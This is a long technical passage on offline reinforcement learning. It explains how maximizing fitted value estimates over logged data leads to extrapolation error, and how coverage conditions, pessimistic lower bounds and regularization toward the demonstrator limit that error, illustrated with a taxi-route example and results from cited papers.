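In problems with several steps, the learning algorithm itself performs the same search, because the regression target of fitted Q iteration, r + γ max_{a′} f(s′,a′), uses the highest current estimate at the next state. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how the maximum selects an estimate that is too high, and later updates then carry the error back to the states that lead to s′.

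Small errors can add up. Suppose that at every junction two actions are equally good and lead to the same next junction, and that each estimate is off by +0.1 or −0.1 with equal probability. The average error is zero, but the larger of the two errors is +0.1 three times out of four, so the maximum is too high by 0.05 on average. If each junction has fresh errors, the total overestimate is 0.05/(1−γ), which is 0.25 at γ = 0.8 and 5 at γ = 0.99. With ten actions at each junction, the total overestimate nearly doubles.

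An action that never appears in the record is a more extreme case, because no update ever changes its estimate. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the maximum may still select such an action if its starting value is high. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that, with repeated sampling from a fixed record, table-based Q-learning, which makes the same update one transition at a time, converges to the optimal values of a different environment. In that environment, the transition probabilities are the recorded frequencies, and every unrecorded action ends the process with a reward equal to its starting value in the table.

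On the two-state road, whether the learned policy leaves the data depends on where the analyst sets the zero of the reward scale. Suppose the demonstrator never turns off and each step on the main road takes one minute, which the analyst records as a reward of −1. With γ = 0.8, staying is worth −5. If the table starts at zero, turning off keeps the value 0 forever, so the maximum selects it. The estimate for staying becomes −1 + 0.8 × 0 = −1 instead of −5, no matter how many steps on the main road the record contains. If the analyst instead adds 2 to every reward, the value of every policy rises by 10, because the process never ends, and their ranking does not change. Staying is now worth 5, which is more than 0, so the same algorithm stays on the main road.

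### What trained networks do

A neural network estimates the value of an unrecorded action by extrapolating from the recorded ones. *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) notes that common networks, built from rectified linear units, tend to extrapolate in a straight line outside their training data. If the fitted value is rising at the edge of the recorded actions, it keeps rising until the action reaches the largest force or speed the robot allows.

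The experiment used four datasets from D4RL, a standard collection of offline data for simulated robots. It fitted a value function using only the recorded next actions, then found the action with the highest fitted value in each recorded state. The table gives the average size of these actions as a fraction of the largest possible size.

| Dataset | Recorded actions | Actions with the highest fitted value |
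|---|---|---|
| One-legged hopping robot | 0.62 | 0.95 |
| Robot hand turning a pen | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| Four-legged robot, small maze | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| Four-legged robot, very large maze | 0.81 | 0.98 |

Layer normalization, a common technique for keeping a network's outputs within bounds, changed the first value to 0.94 and left the others the same. The fitting step did not take a maximum, so these departures come from choosing the highest value once at the end, without the spreading described above. The pen task is one of a group of tasks whose data come from human demonstrations and cover a narrow range of states and actions, according to *Diffusion Policy with Behavioral Advantage Correction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

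Large actions aren't necessarily bad, since full force is the best choice in some control problems. The table therefore shows that maximizing leads away from typical recorded actions, but not how much reward is lost. The same paper also describes networks fitted to a function that increases with distance from a center, using data only from a disc around that center. It reports that the networks severely overestimate the function outside the disc. But the function does keep increasing there, so this example mainly shows that a network continues a trend, whether or not the trend is real.

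Showing that a value estimate is too high requires running the learned policy and comparing its actual return with the estimate. *Towards an Adaptive Social Game-Playing Robot* (2025) had no environment to run policies in, so it compared predicted values at the start of a game with the average return in the log, which was −1.36. An uncorrected neural version of fitted Q iteration predicted far higher values, which varied widely with the training settings. The paper interprets this as overestimation. Some of the difference could in principle be real improvement over the logged behavior, but that wouldn't explain why the predictions varied so much.

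Fujimoto and colleagues had made the direct comparison in 2018, and much of this work stems from their experiments. They coined the term extrapolation error for unrealistic values at state-action pairs missing from the data. They trained DDPG on three fixed datasets from the hopping robot. In this algorithm, one network estimates values and another learns to choose actions with high estimated values. They then ran the learned policies to measure their actual returns.

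The first dataset came from a million-step training run with a lot of added noise, so that it would contain many different states and actions. The learned policy still did much worse than the one that had collected the data, and its value estimates were highly unstable. In the second experiment, two copies of the algorithm trained at the same time on the same data, but only one chose the actions that generated it. The other copy performed worse in every trial. Because the algorithm and data were identical, the difference must come from which copy's mistakes the data could correct. When the acting copy overestimated an action, it tried the action, and the disappointing result entered the dataset. The passive copy overestimated other actions, which the acting copy never tried, so the dataset had no results to correct those estimates.

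The third dataset consisted of a million transitions from an expert policy. The learned policy soon began to take actions the expert would not have taken, its value estimates diverged, and it failed to learn the task. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) found a similar pattern in Atari games with data from a single policy. The standard algorithms did worse than the policy that produced the data, while the algorithms with the best results also had stable value estimates.

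### Why the guarantee depends on the learned policy

The same problem appears in the theory of fitted Q iteration, where one term depends on the learned policy's own occupancy. This term comes from an identity that compares two policies, π and π′, using any candidate value function f. The telescoping identity already expresses the error in f's predicted value for π, J_f(π) − J(π), as an average Bellman error under π.

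Now let π′ choose the actions, but at each state look up the average value f(s_t,π) that f assigns to π. The discounted sum

Σ_t γ^t E_{π′}[ f(s_t,π) − r_t − γ f(s_{t+1},π) ]

telescopes in the same way, leaving J_f(π) − J(π′). The last two terms in the brackets average to the one-step prediction (T^π f)(s_t,a_t), so

J(π′) − J_f(π) = (1/(1−γ)) E_{d^{π′}}[ (T^π f)(s,a) − f(s,π) ].

Adding and subtracting f(s,a), whose average over the actions of π′ is f(s,π′), and then adding the telescoping identity for π gives

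J(π′) − J(π) = (1/(1−γ)) ( E_{d^{π′}}[ f(s,π′) − f(s,π) ] + E_{d^{π′}}[ T^π f − f ] + E_{d^π}[ f − T^π f ] ).

Jiang and Xie call this the generalized performance-difference lemma. If f is the true value function Q^π, the two Bellman error terms are zero, which leaves the original lemma Kakade and Langford proved in 2002.

To apply it, let π′ be an optimal policy π* and π the policy π_f that takes the action with the highest f in every state. The expression f(s,π*) − f(s,π_f) can't be positive, because no action has a higher f than the one π_f takes. Dropping it leaves the inequality for fitted Q iteration that appeared earlier without a derivation,

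J(π*) − J(π_f) ≤ (1/(1−γ)) ( E_{d^{π*}}[ T f − f ] + E_{d^{π_f}}[ f − T f ] ),

where T uses the best-looking next action. The learned policy can fall short because f is too low where the optimal policy goes or because f is too high where the learned policy goes. The search raises the latter term, since π_f goes where f is high.

Choosing a road is a one-step problem, so γ is 0 and the Bellman error is the measured success rate minus the true one. Suppose the main road's measured and true rates are both 0.8, while the chosen side road has a measured rate of 0.9 and a true rate of 0.5. The Bellman error is 0 on the main road and 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 on the side road, and the term the inequality drops is 0.8 − 0.9 = −0.1. These three values add up to the actual loss of 0.3, while the inequality gives an upper bound of 0.4.

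An analyst doesn't see these errors, only the fit to the record. Changing distributions in both terms, as in the bound for a fixed policy, gives

J(π*) − J(π_f) ≤ (1/(1−γ)) ( √C_{π*} + √C_{π_f} ) √( E_{d^D}[ (f − T f)² ] ).

In the road example, the mean squared error over the record is about 0.0025, almost all of it from the side roads, so the typical error is 0.05. The two square roots are 1.05 for the main road and 31.6 for a side road. The bound is then about 1.6, which is uninformative because success rates between 0 and 1 can't differ by more than 1. If the search could return only the main road, the bound would be about 0.1.

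A similar argument applies when the analyst evaluates every policy in a class Π separately and returns the policy π̂ with the highest estimate Ĵ. Since Ĵ(π̂) is at least Ĵ(π*),

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ ( J(π*) − Ĵ(π*) ) + ( Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂) ).

The loss is at most the underestimate for the best policy plus the overestimate for the chosen one. Searching many policies adds little to the sampling error. In Jiang and Xie's guarantee for this method, the number of policies enters only through its logarithm, which is 13.8 for a million policies. The largest C_π in the class can weaken the guarantee much more.

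### Coverage of every policy

π_f depends on the sampled data. In the road example, one dataset leads to side road 12 and the next to side road 85. Assuming only that C_{π_f} is small would amount to assuming that the search goes well, so theorists assumed all-policy coverage, which means a bounded coefficient for every policy the algorithm could return. This condition is sufficient for success. The inequality is an upper bound, so it doesn't prove that a learned policy will leave the data. The evidence that this happens comes from examples and experiments.

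*Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration* used a two-armed bandit to show that the assumption can be stronger than the task requires. The gap can grow with the number of steps. In the 20-step tree with two actions, the demonstrator who takes the best turn 70% of the time takes the wrong turn at every junction with probability 0.3^20. The coefficient for that path is therefore about 29 billion, compared with 1,253 for the best path.

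Better data collection can't solve this, since in a tree with |A| actions and H steps some path has a coefficient of at least |A|^H under any dataset. Chen and Jiang also show that the difficulty is more than a weakness of the bound. In their construction, every path in the tree ends in a payment of 1 with probability ½, except for one path where the probability is ½ + ε. Finding that path is like finding the one slightly better machine among |A|^H slot machines, which takes on the order of

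|A|^H ln(1/δ) / ε²

trials. For 20 steps, two actions and ε = 0.1, the first and last factors alone give about 105 million. The analyst may choose the data distribution, or even explore interactively, and the function classes satisfy both realizability and completeness. They are also small in the sense that matters for the bounds, since the logarithm of the number of candidate value functions is H ln|A|, or 13.9.

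Xie, Foster and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning*, turned the limit on what data collection can achieve into a definition. The coverability of an environment is the smallest all-policy coefficient that any data distribution could achieve, even one designed by someone who knows the environment completely. If d_h^π(s,a) is the probability that π is in state s and takes action a at step h, and μ_h is the data distribution at that step, then

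C_cov = min over μ of max over π, h, s, a of d_h^π(s,a) / μ_h(s,a).

Liu and colleagues state an equivalent form that is easier to compute:

C_cov = max over h of Σ_{s,a} max over π of d_h^π(s,a).

To keep every ratio at a given step from exceeding C, the data must give each state-action pair at least 1/C times the highest probability with which any policy can reach it. The data's probabilities sum to one, so C must be at least the sum of these highest probabilities over all pairs. Data that gives each pair a probability proportional to its highest probability achieves this minimum.

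For each of the 1,048,576 final pairs in the tree, some policy reaches that pair with certainty, so the sum is 1,048,576. In a grid of one-way streets where every turn goes east or south, there are still 1,048,576 routes of 20 turns, but after 19 turns a car can be at only 20 junctions. With two actions at each junction, the sum is 40.

Coverability can also stay small when there are many possible observations. Suppose the state is a camera image taken at each junction, so it almost never repeats, but the junction alone determines which images are likely and where each turn leads. Take a data distribution that visits all junctions equally often and chooses actions uniformly. The probability of an image given the junction is the same under the policy and the data, so it cancels in the ratio, which is then at most the number of junctions times the number of actions. Chen and Jiang prove this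 bound for environments with a few hidden states behind rich observations, and show that a mixture of data from ordinary policies achieves it.

A similar argument explains the earlier bound for low-rank transitions with d features. Under such transitions, every policy's state distribution is a linear combination of the same d functions. We can choose d policies whose state distributions combine to give any other policy's, with coefficients between −1 and 1. Any policy is therefore at most d times as likely to visit a given state as an equal mixture of the d chosen policies. If the data's actions are chosen uniformly, the ratio for state-action pairs is at most d|A|. With ten features and two actions, the all-policy coefficient can be as low as 20, regardless of the number of states.

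Coverability describes the best possible record, which may be very different from the actual one. If the best route in the one-way grid runs along its northern edge, a single wrong turn takes the car off that edge permanently. For a demonstrator who takes each correct turn with probability 0.7, the coefficient of that route is again about 1,250, although C_cov is 40. Xie and colleagues prove that, under Bellman completeness, low coverability is enough for an algorithm that can act in the environment to explore efficiently, even if it doesn't know the ideal data distribution. An algorithm limited to a fixed set of demonstrations can't collect the missing records.

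### When a maximizing policy stays close to the data

A near-optimal demonstrator removes most of the cost of concentration, as the coefficients of 2.8 and 1.2 for the 95% and 99% demonstrators show. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) gives a finer measure for an algorithm that makes cautious estimates where data are scarce. The main part of its error bound weights the randomness at each state-action pair by

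d^{π*}(s,a) / √( d^D(s,a) ).

If every step of the 20-step tree is equally random, this part of the error is about 1.3 times as large with the 95% demonstrator as with a perfect one, and about 10.5 times as large with the 70% demonstrator. The error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so matching the accuracy from perfect demonstrations takes about 1.8 times as much data with the 95% demonstrator and about 110 times as much with the 70% demonstrator.

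The search also causes little harm when the alternatives are clearly bad and this is evident from the record. If the side roads had a true success rate of 0.1, the chance that any of the 100 would have eight or more successes in ten trips would be about one in 27,000, and the company would stay on the main road. This requires some records of the bad options. It also requires rewards that the analyst can trust, because an inferred reward can be too high for some options, and a maximizer tends to choose those.

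Good demonstrations often lack records of bad options. If the demonstrator is perfect and deterministic, the optimal policy has a concentrability coefficient of exactly 1, the smallest possible, but any policy that acts differently in a state the demonstrator visits has an infinite one. An ordinary maximizer compares the well-documented best action with alternatives that are missing from the data, and it leaves the data if it overestimates even one of them enough to rank it first. This is consistent with what happened when Fujimoto and colleagues trained the hopping robot on a million transitions from an expert. Pessimism, which chooses the policy with the highest worst-case value, aims to remove the need to cover these alternatives.

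## Does choosing policies by their worst plausible value solve the problem?

Pessimism scores each policy by a lower bound on its value and returns the policy with the highest score. Let J⁻(π) be such a bound, computed from the data, and suppose that with probability at least 1−δ it is valid for every policy in the class at once. If π̂ is the policy the learner returns and π is any other policy in the class, then

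J(π̂) ≥ J⁻(π̂) ≥ J⁻(π).

The first inequality holds because the bound is valid, and the second because π̂ has the highest bound. It follows that

J(π) − J(π̂) ≤ J(π) − J⁻(π).

The loss against π is at most the gap between J(π) and its lower bound, which can't exceed the width of a valid confidence interval for J(π). This bound doesn't depend on how well the data cover π̂ or any other policy besides π. So the data have to cover only one good comparison policy, instead of every policy the search might return.

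A learner that picks the policy with the highest estimated value can also lose value by overestimating the policy it picks. Using a valid lower bound instead removes that part of the loss, but the lower bound underestimates the best policy by more, because the learner subtracts a margin from that policy's estimate too.

In the taxi company's records, the main road has 9,000 trips and each of 100 side roads has 10. Hoeffding's inequality gives lower bounds for all 101 roads with joint confidence 95% if the company subtracts

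√( ln(101/0.05) / (2n) )

from the measured rate of a road with n trips. The margin is about 0.02 for the main road and 0.62 for a side road. The main road's lower bound is then about 0.78, while a side road with ten successes in ten trips gets only 0.38. The company therefore takes the main road and is on time 80% of the time, compared with 55% when it picked the highest measured rate.

A side road with a perfect record would need 79 trips before its worst plausible value exceeded the main road's. One with a true success rate of 95% would need about 130, so the company would never choose it with only 10 trips. This is consistent with the guarantee, which limits the loss only against well-covered policies. The loss relative to the main road is at most twice the margin, or 0.04. For a side road, the same calculation gives 1.2, which is no restriction because the loss cannot exceed 1.

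### Subtracting a penalty at every state and action

In problems with several steps, a learner can subtract a margin inside each update. Chen and colleagues analyze an algorithm of this pointwise kind, which builds on work by Jin and colleagues in 2021, among others. It counts how often each state-action pair occurs, N(s,a), and uses the recorded frequencies P̂ as transition probabilities. It then repeats the update

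Q̂(s,a) ← max{ R(s,a) + γ Σ P̂(s′|s,a) V̂(s′) − b(s,a), 0 },

where V̂(s′) is the highest Q̂ at s′. The penalty b(s,a) has to exceed the error that P̂ causes in the one-step prediction. A simple choice is of order 1/((1−γ)√N(s,a)). A sharper one replaces the factor 1/(1−γ) with the standard deviation of V̂(s′) and adds a smaller term, so it is low when the likely next states have similar values. For an unrecorded action, the penalty is the entire range of values and the estimate is zero.

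On the two-state road, suppose the demonstrator never turned off and the main road gives a reward of 0.5 per step. With plenty of data and γ = 0.8, the estimate for staying is close to 2.5 and the estimate for turning off is 0, so the learner stays. If the side street gives 1 per step, the learner loses 1.5 by staying, but it could not have known that from the records. Zero is a safe default only because rewards are non-negative here. With a reward of −1 per minute, the learner would have to start from the lowest value the side street could have.

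The final estimates are lower bounds on the learned policy's value. Suppose some estimate were too high, and let D > 0 be the largest excess over all state-action pairs. At the pair where the excess is D, the penalty already covers the error in P̂, so the excess can come only from the estimates at the next states. Those are too high by at most D, and the update discounts them by γ, so D ≤ γD. This is impossible because D is positive and γ < 1.

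The loss depends on the penalties only where the optimal policy π* goes. At each pair, the pessimistic prediction can fall short of the true one by at most 2b, once for the penalty and once for the error it guards against. Adding up these shortfalls along the optimal policy's trips gives, apart from small terms,

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ (2/(1−γ)) E_{d^{π*}}[ b(s,a) ].

A pair that the optimal policy never visits can have the largest possible penalty without affecting this bound.

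### How much data it takes

Let C* be the concentrability coefficient of the optimal policy and S the number of states. With the sharper penalty, a loss of at most ε requires on the order of

S C* / ( (1−γ)³ ε² )

transitions, ignoring logarithms. Chen and colleagues credit this result to Li and colleagues (2024). The number of actions doesn't appear, and the learner doesn't need to know C*. For 1,000 states, 10 actions, γ = 0.8, C* = 2 and ε = 0.5, the formula gives a million transitions if the constant is one. That environment has ten million transition probabilities, so the data would be too few to estimate it accurately but could still be enough to find a good policy.

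No algorithm can do better by more than constant and logarithmic factors. Chen and colleagues prove this with a construction in which all states but one give a reward of 1 per step and have two actions, one of which is slightly more likely to keep the process in that state. Together, those states make up 1/C of the data, where C is within a factor of two of C*. Knowing the better action in one state doesn't help identify the better action in another, so the learner has to solve about S separate problems, each with about 1/(CS) of the data.

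The product S·C* can overstate how much data is needed when a policy concentrates on a few states. Suppose the data cover 1,000 states equally and always record the right action, and the optimal policy stays in one of them. C* is then 1,000 and S·C* is a million, but one record in a thousand is useful, so it should take only about a thousand records to get each useful one. Li and colleagues correct for this with a clipped coefficient, which replaces d^{π*}(s,a) by 1/S wherever it is larger. In this example the clipped coefficient is 1, and S times it is 1,000. Many of the upper and lower bounds hold with this smaller coefficient, which removes part of the extra data that concentration seemed to require.

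### When the demonstrator is an expert

If the record comes from the optimal policy itself, C* equals 1. This is the usual setting for imitation learning, and Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, asked in 2021 whether pessimism does well there too. For one-step problems with S ≥ 2 states and N records, they show that its expected loss is at most of order

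√( S (C* − 1) / N ) + S/N,

ignoring logarithms. With 100 states and 10,000 records, this is 0.01 for C* = 1 and 0.11 for C* = 2. Halving the loss takes twice as much data in the expert case and about four times as much otherwise.

The expert case is easier because a deterministic expert leaves only one recorded action in each state. The learner repeats that action, so it can lose value only in states missing from the data. A state that makes up a share p of visits is missing from N records with probability (1−p)^N. Its expected contribution to the loss is at most p(1−p)^N, which never exceeds about 1/(2.7N), so S states together contribute at most about S/(2.7N). For problems with many steps, Rashidinejad and colleagues prove the faster 1/N rate only when C* is very close to 1.

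Pessimism keeps a value-maximizing learner trained on expert data from choosing actions the data don't cover, but it does so by copying the expert, so the rewards have almost no influence on the result. To improve on the demonstrator, the learner needs records in which the demonstrator sometimes did something better than usual.

When a demonstrator is usually right, copying it can work better than using the measured rewards. Suppose a problem has a single state and the best action makes up two-thirds of the data, so C* = 1.5. A learner that ignores the rewards and picks the most frequent action is wrong with probability at most about 0.3% after 100 records, and this probability falls exponentially with more records. Pessimism has a guarantee of only order 1/√N, where N is the number of records. But if the best action makes up less than half of the data, picking the most frequent action can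 fail completely, while pessimism keeps its guarantee. With a very large penalty, pessimism picks the most frequent action, and with no penalty it picks the action with the highest average reward. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that no single setting of the penalty is best in both situations.

### One lower bound for the whole policy

Counting visits doesn't work when states rarely repeat. For large state spaces, Xie, Cheng and colleagues, in *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, proposed in 2021 to compute one lower bound per policy from a class F of candidate value functions. For each policy π, their method

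1. estimates the squared Bellman error of every candidate f on the data, subtracting the transition noise with a second function as in Bellman residual minimization;
2. keeps the candidates whose estimated error is below a threshold, which together form the version space;
3. takes the lowest starting value f(s_0,π) among them as J⁻(π).

The method returns the policy with the highest J⁻. The threshold is large enough that Q^π stays in the version space with high probability, which makes J⁻(π) a valid lower bound on the value of π.

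Considering whole functions can give a much higher bound than penalizing each state separately. Suppose an analyst knows that one of two streets gives a reward of 1 per step forever and the other gives nothing, but the data don't show which is which. A policy starts on either street with equal probability. Each street on its own could be worth 0, so the pointwise bound for the policy is 0. But both candidate functions assign 5 to one street and 0 to the other, so the version-space bound is their shared average of 2.5, which is the policy's exact value.

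If F contains Q^π for every policy in the class Π and is Bellman complete for each of them, the loss against any covered policy π is at most of order

(V_max/(1−γ)) √( C_π log(|F||Π|/δ) / n ).

This bound has nearly the same form as the earlier one for evaluating a fixed policy. Xie and colleagues also show that feature coverage can replace a bounded C_π. If the demonstrator's policy is in the class, its coefficient is 1, so with enough data the learned policy can't be much worse than the demonstrator's.

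Their theorem also applies to policies that the data cover only partly. Suppose a policy spends 1% of its time in states absent from the data, so that C_π is infinite. The proof divides the policy's occupancy into a covered part and an uncovered part. With returns between 0 and 5 and γ = 0.8, the uncovered 1% adds at most 0.45 to the loss, up to a constant. It adds less if the surviving candidates nearly agree in those states. The division appears only in the proof, so the analyst doesn't have to choose it.

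The main drawback is computation. With a million policies and a million candidate functions, an exact search has to examine a trillion combinations, and each one requires its own minimization to remove noise. Xie and colleagues therefore give a practical version with a slightly weaker guarantee. The pointwise method needs much less computation when the states are few enough to count. With a million transitions and γ = 0.8, about 70 rounds of updates bring it to within a millionth of its final estimates.

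### A good policy and a useful certificate

Pessimism supports a relative and an absolute claim about the policy π̂ it returns. The relative claim is that π̂'s value is not much lower than that of any covered policy in the class. The absolute claim is that its value is at least J⁻(π̂). This bound still holds after searching for the policy with the highest J⁻, because J⁻ is valid for all policies at once. The company can therefore state with 95% confidence that its chosen road gets passengers there on time at least 78% of the time.

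A policy can be nearly as good as any covered alternative and still have a low certified value. If the main road's success rate were 0.3 and the side roads' records were too short to show a higher rate, a pessimistic rule might still select the main road, but the certificate would be only about 0.28.

A good policy can also have an uninformative certificate. On the two-state road where the demonstrator turns off with probability 0.01 at each step, turning off at once is worth 4 if the side street pays 1 per step. A candidate function that assigns 0 to turning off and to the side street is wrong only on the side street, and its mean squared Bellman error on the data is again 0.038. If F contains the required value functions exactly, the theorem of Xie and colleagues sets the threshold at 139 V_max² log(|F||Π|/δ)/n, which is about 0.106 for a million transitions, a million candidates, a million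 policies and δ = 0.05. The false candidate's error is below this threshold, so it is not ruled out, and J⁻ for turning off is 0. Ruling it out would take about 2.8 million transitions, although the data already contain tens of thousands of steps on the side street.

An analyst could use a lower threshold, since the constants in such theorems allow for the worst case. That might give a better policy, but the proof that J⁻ is valid would no longer apply. The same is true of practical algorithms that subtract a tuned penalty that has not been shown to exceed the estimation error.

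The relative claim is also harder to use in practice because its bound depends on C_π for the comparison policy, which the analyst usually doesn't know, whereas the algorithm computes J⁻(π̂). A company deciding whether to use the new routes would need the absolute claim.

### When only the optimal value function is in the class

The version-space guarantee requires F to contain the value function of every policy the learner considers, but algorithms related to Q-learning model only the optimal value function, Q*. A popular example is conservative Q-learning, which lowers the estimated values of actions outside the data. *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (Liu, Snyder and Wei, 2026) proves that coverage of the optimal policy, Bellman completeness and a class containing Q* are not enough, even together.

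In the example, a trip begins with a choice between two actions. One has an average reward of ½ and leads through a large group of intermediate states to a state A. The other has an average reward of ½ + Δ and leads through another large group to a state B. At both A and B, the right final action earns a further reward of 1. At B, the right action is the one recorded in the data. At A, it is one of two actions that never appear in the data, and the learner doesn't know which.

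The optimal policy goes to B, and the data cover it with a coefficient of at most 2. To follow it, the learner has to find out which first action leads to B. The difference in the first reward reveals this only after about 1/Δ² records. Following the recorded transitions doesn't help, since the intermediate states are so numerous that hardly any of them occurs twice. The value functions don't help either, because every intermediate state has an optimal value of 1. To bring the expected loss down to ε, any algorithm needs on the order of at least

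(1/ε) min{ √S, 1/Δ² }

transitions, even though F contains only four functions. With Δ = 0.01 and a hundred million states, the minimum is 10,000, and making Δ smaller and S larger raises it without limit.

In this example, the data determine Q* except for the small difference Δ and the values of the unrecorded actions at A. But nearly identical value functions imply different decisions, and a wrong decision can lose a lot of value. A class containing the value functions of every policy would help distinguish the two groups, because the policy that always takes the recorded final action has different values in them.

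Liu and colleagues therefore split the loss into the error in estimating the value function and the difficulty of choosing one policy that does well under every value function still plausible. They identify several conditions that control the second part. One is a clear gap between the best and second-best actions in every state, which the example lacks when Δ is small. Another is a regularized objective that rewards the learner for staying close to a reference policy.

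### Why staying close to the demonstrator is weaker than coverage

Regularization often uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which at a state s is

Σ_a π(a|s) ln( π(a|s) / π_D(a|s) )

when the demonstrator's policy π_D is the reference. The learner maximizes the total reward minus 1/η times the total divergence along its own path. In a one-step problem, the best policy then chooses each action with probability proportional to π_D(a) e^{η r(a)}, where r(a) is the reward the learner assigns to it. A small η keeps the policy close to the demonstrator, and a large η lets it follow the reward.

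This penalty does not depend on the amount of data. Suppose the company compares only the main road, with 90% of the trips and a measured rate of 0.8, and one side road, with 0.1% of the trips and a measured rate of 0.9. It takes the side road 14% of the time if η is 50 and 96% of the time if η is 100. As long as the shares stay fixed, these figures are the same whether the side road's rate comes from 10 trips or 10,000. The confidence margin, however, would fall from 0.62 with 10 trips to about 0.02 with 10,000.

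The divergence also grows much more slowly than the coefficient, so a small divergence does not guarantee a small coefficient. In the 20-junction tree, if the demonstrator takes each best turn 70% of the time, the optimal policy has a coefficient of 1,253 but a divergence from the demonstrator of only ln(1,253), or about 7.1.

If the reference policy also generated the data, the regularized optimal policy takes only actions that the reference takes, so its coefficient is finite. Hao, Jiang and Qiu (2026), in *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization*, point this out. Finite can still mean very large, and if the reference differs from the policy that produced the data, even finiteness needs a separate assumption. Hao and colleagues study that more general case and assume single-policy coverage of the regularized optimum, with coefficient C. For problems with H steps, S states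 and A actions, a Q-learning algorithm without pessimism needs at most on the order of

η e^{ηH(H+1)} H⁸ S A C / ε

trajectories, ignoring logarithms. Adding pessimism lowers this to

η H⁷ S A C / ε.

For 20 steps and η = 0.1, pessimism removes an exponential factor of about 1.7 × 10^18 from the upper bound. The algorithm without pessimism may do better than its upper bound.

Both bounds grow like 1/ε instead of the usual 1/ε². This rate applies to the regularized objective, which subtracts a penalty for departing from the reference policy. Getting within ε of the best policy by the original reward requires a large η, because the penalty on that policy is its divergence from the reference divided by η. In the tree, with the 70% demonstrator as the reference, reducing this penalty to 0.1 requires an η of about 71. Since η has to grow like 1/ε, the pessimistic bound again grows like 1/ε², and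 the exponential factor in the other bound becomes enormous.

The chi-squared divergence between a policy's occupancy and the data distribution is much closer to a measure of coverage. It equals E_{d^D}[w²] − 1, where w = d^π/d^D, and the second moment E_{d^D}[w²] can replace C_π in the evaluation bound. At the end of the best path in the tree, the chi-squared divergence is 1,252 and the KL divergence is 7.1.

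Zhan, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realizability and Single-policy Concentrability*, use a family of penalties that includes this one. Their algorithm searches directly for an occupancy, written as a ratio w to the data distribution, and maximizes

E_{d^D}[ w(s,a) R(s,a) ] − α E_{d^D}[ f(w(s,a)) ],

subject to the balance condition that every occupancy satisfies. If f is quadratic, the penalty is the chi-squared divergence up to scaling and a constant. The algorithm needs a class containing the optimal ratio for this objective and another containing a matching value function. It needs no Bellman completeness and no functions for other policies, which makes its assumptions among the weakest in this literature.

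The drawback is a slower rate. For a fixed α, the error bound of Zhan and colleagues shrinks like n^{−1/4}, so halving it takes 16 times as much data. The bound also grows as α shrinks, and α has to shrink for the regularized optimum to approach the real one. The regularization can't be dropped, because the algorithm can fail without it, as they show with a counterexample. The basic version also requires the demonstrator's action probabilities, although a cloned policy can take their place.

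### Averaging over environments instead

A Bayesian learner considers the same plausible environments as a pessimistic one but maximizes the average return over them, weighted by a posterior distribution. Its policy can depend on everything it has observed, so it can try an unfamiliar action and change course if the result is bad. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* with two slot machines and 100 plays. All the data come from the first machine, which pays half the time. A sufficiently pessimistic learner always plays the first machine, while the Bayesian learner tries the second briefly and then keeps to whichever seems better.

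Trying the second machine ten times before committing would lose 5 of the 50 expected payouts if that machine never paid, but would gain 50 if it always did. Ni and colleagues describe the general difference with two coverage ratios, one for the worst-case objective and one for the Bayesian objective, which averages over the posterior. The worst-case ratio can be arbitrarily large, but averaging keeps the Bayesian ratio bounded.

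However, the average return does not guarantee how well a policy will perform. The data contain nothing about the second machine, so its posterior is the same as its prior. If the machine is worse than the prior suggests, more records from the first one won't correct the mistake. In the experiments, the posterior comes from disagreement among neural networks trained on the same data. Outside those data, their disagreement depends on their design and random starting weights. The approach also assumes that the risk of trying an unfamiliar action is acceptable, which may be true for a slot machine but not for a medical treatment.

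Ni and colleagues built an algorithm called NEUBAY on this principle and tested it on 33 datasets from simulated robots. It learns 100 models of the environment and trains a policy with memory in them, without penalizing uncertainty. But it stops a simulated run when the models disagree more than they do anywhere on the recorded data, so it is still somewhat cautious. The table compares its average scores with those of the best conservative method that also learns a model of the environment.

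| Benchmark | NEUBAY | Best conservative model-based method |
|---|---|---|
| Locomotion, D4RL (12 datasets) | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| Locomotion, NeoRL (9 datasets) | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| Object manipulation, D4RL (6 datasets) | 21.1 | 28.1 |
| Maze navigation, D4RL (6 datasets) | 28.8 | 64.9 |

Conservative methods do better on average, but the results depend on the data. NEUBAY was among the best methods on 5 of 11 datasets from poor policies and on 5 of 7 from mediocre policies with moderate coverage. It was among the best on only 3 of 15 datasets from mediocre policies with narrow coverage. One of those datasets consists of human demonstrations of turning a pen.

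Adding a penalty to the same algorithm had mixed effects. On one dataset from the hopping robot, the score rose from 54.2 to 105.8. Over all 12 D4RL locomotion datasets, a small penalty made almost no difference, while the largest one lowered the average score from 80.1 to 57.4. A worst-case method can perform much worse if its penalty is too strong, though an average-case method can also fail badly where a penalty would have helped.

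The choice between them therefore depends on the dataset, and the experiments don't show how to make it from the data alone. Ni and colleagues tuned two settings for each dataset by running the learned policies in the simulator. They describe this as common practice for these benchmarks, but a company with only a log of trips can't do it.

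## What changes when the reward is inferred from the demonstrations?

Demonstrations without rewards can still certify a policy that behaves like the demonstrator. Let Pr_E(τ) be the probability that the demonstrator's policy π_E produces the trip τ, and Pr_π(τ) the probability of the same trip under another policy π. The total variation distance between the two,

TV = ½ Σ_τ |Pr_π(τ) − Pr_E(τ)|,

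is the largest difference between the probabilities that any event has under the two policies. If every trip has a return G(τ) between 0 and V_max, then

|J(π) − J(π_E)| = |Σ_τ ( Pr_π(τ) − Pr_E(τ) ) G(τ)| ≤ V_max · TV,

because the positive differences add up to TV and the negative ones to −TV. The bound holds for every reward function with returns in this range, so the analyst doesn't have to know which one the drivers were pursuing. It also contains no concentrability coefficient.

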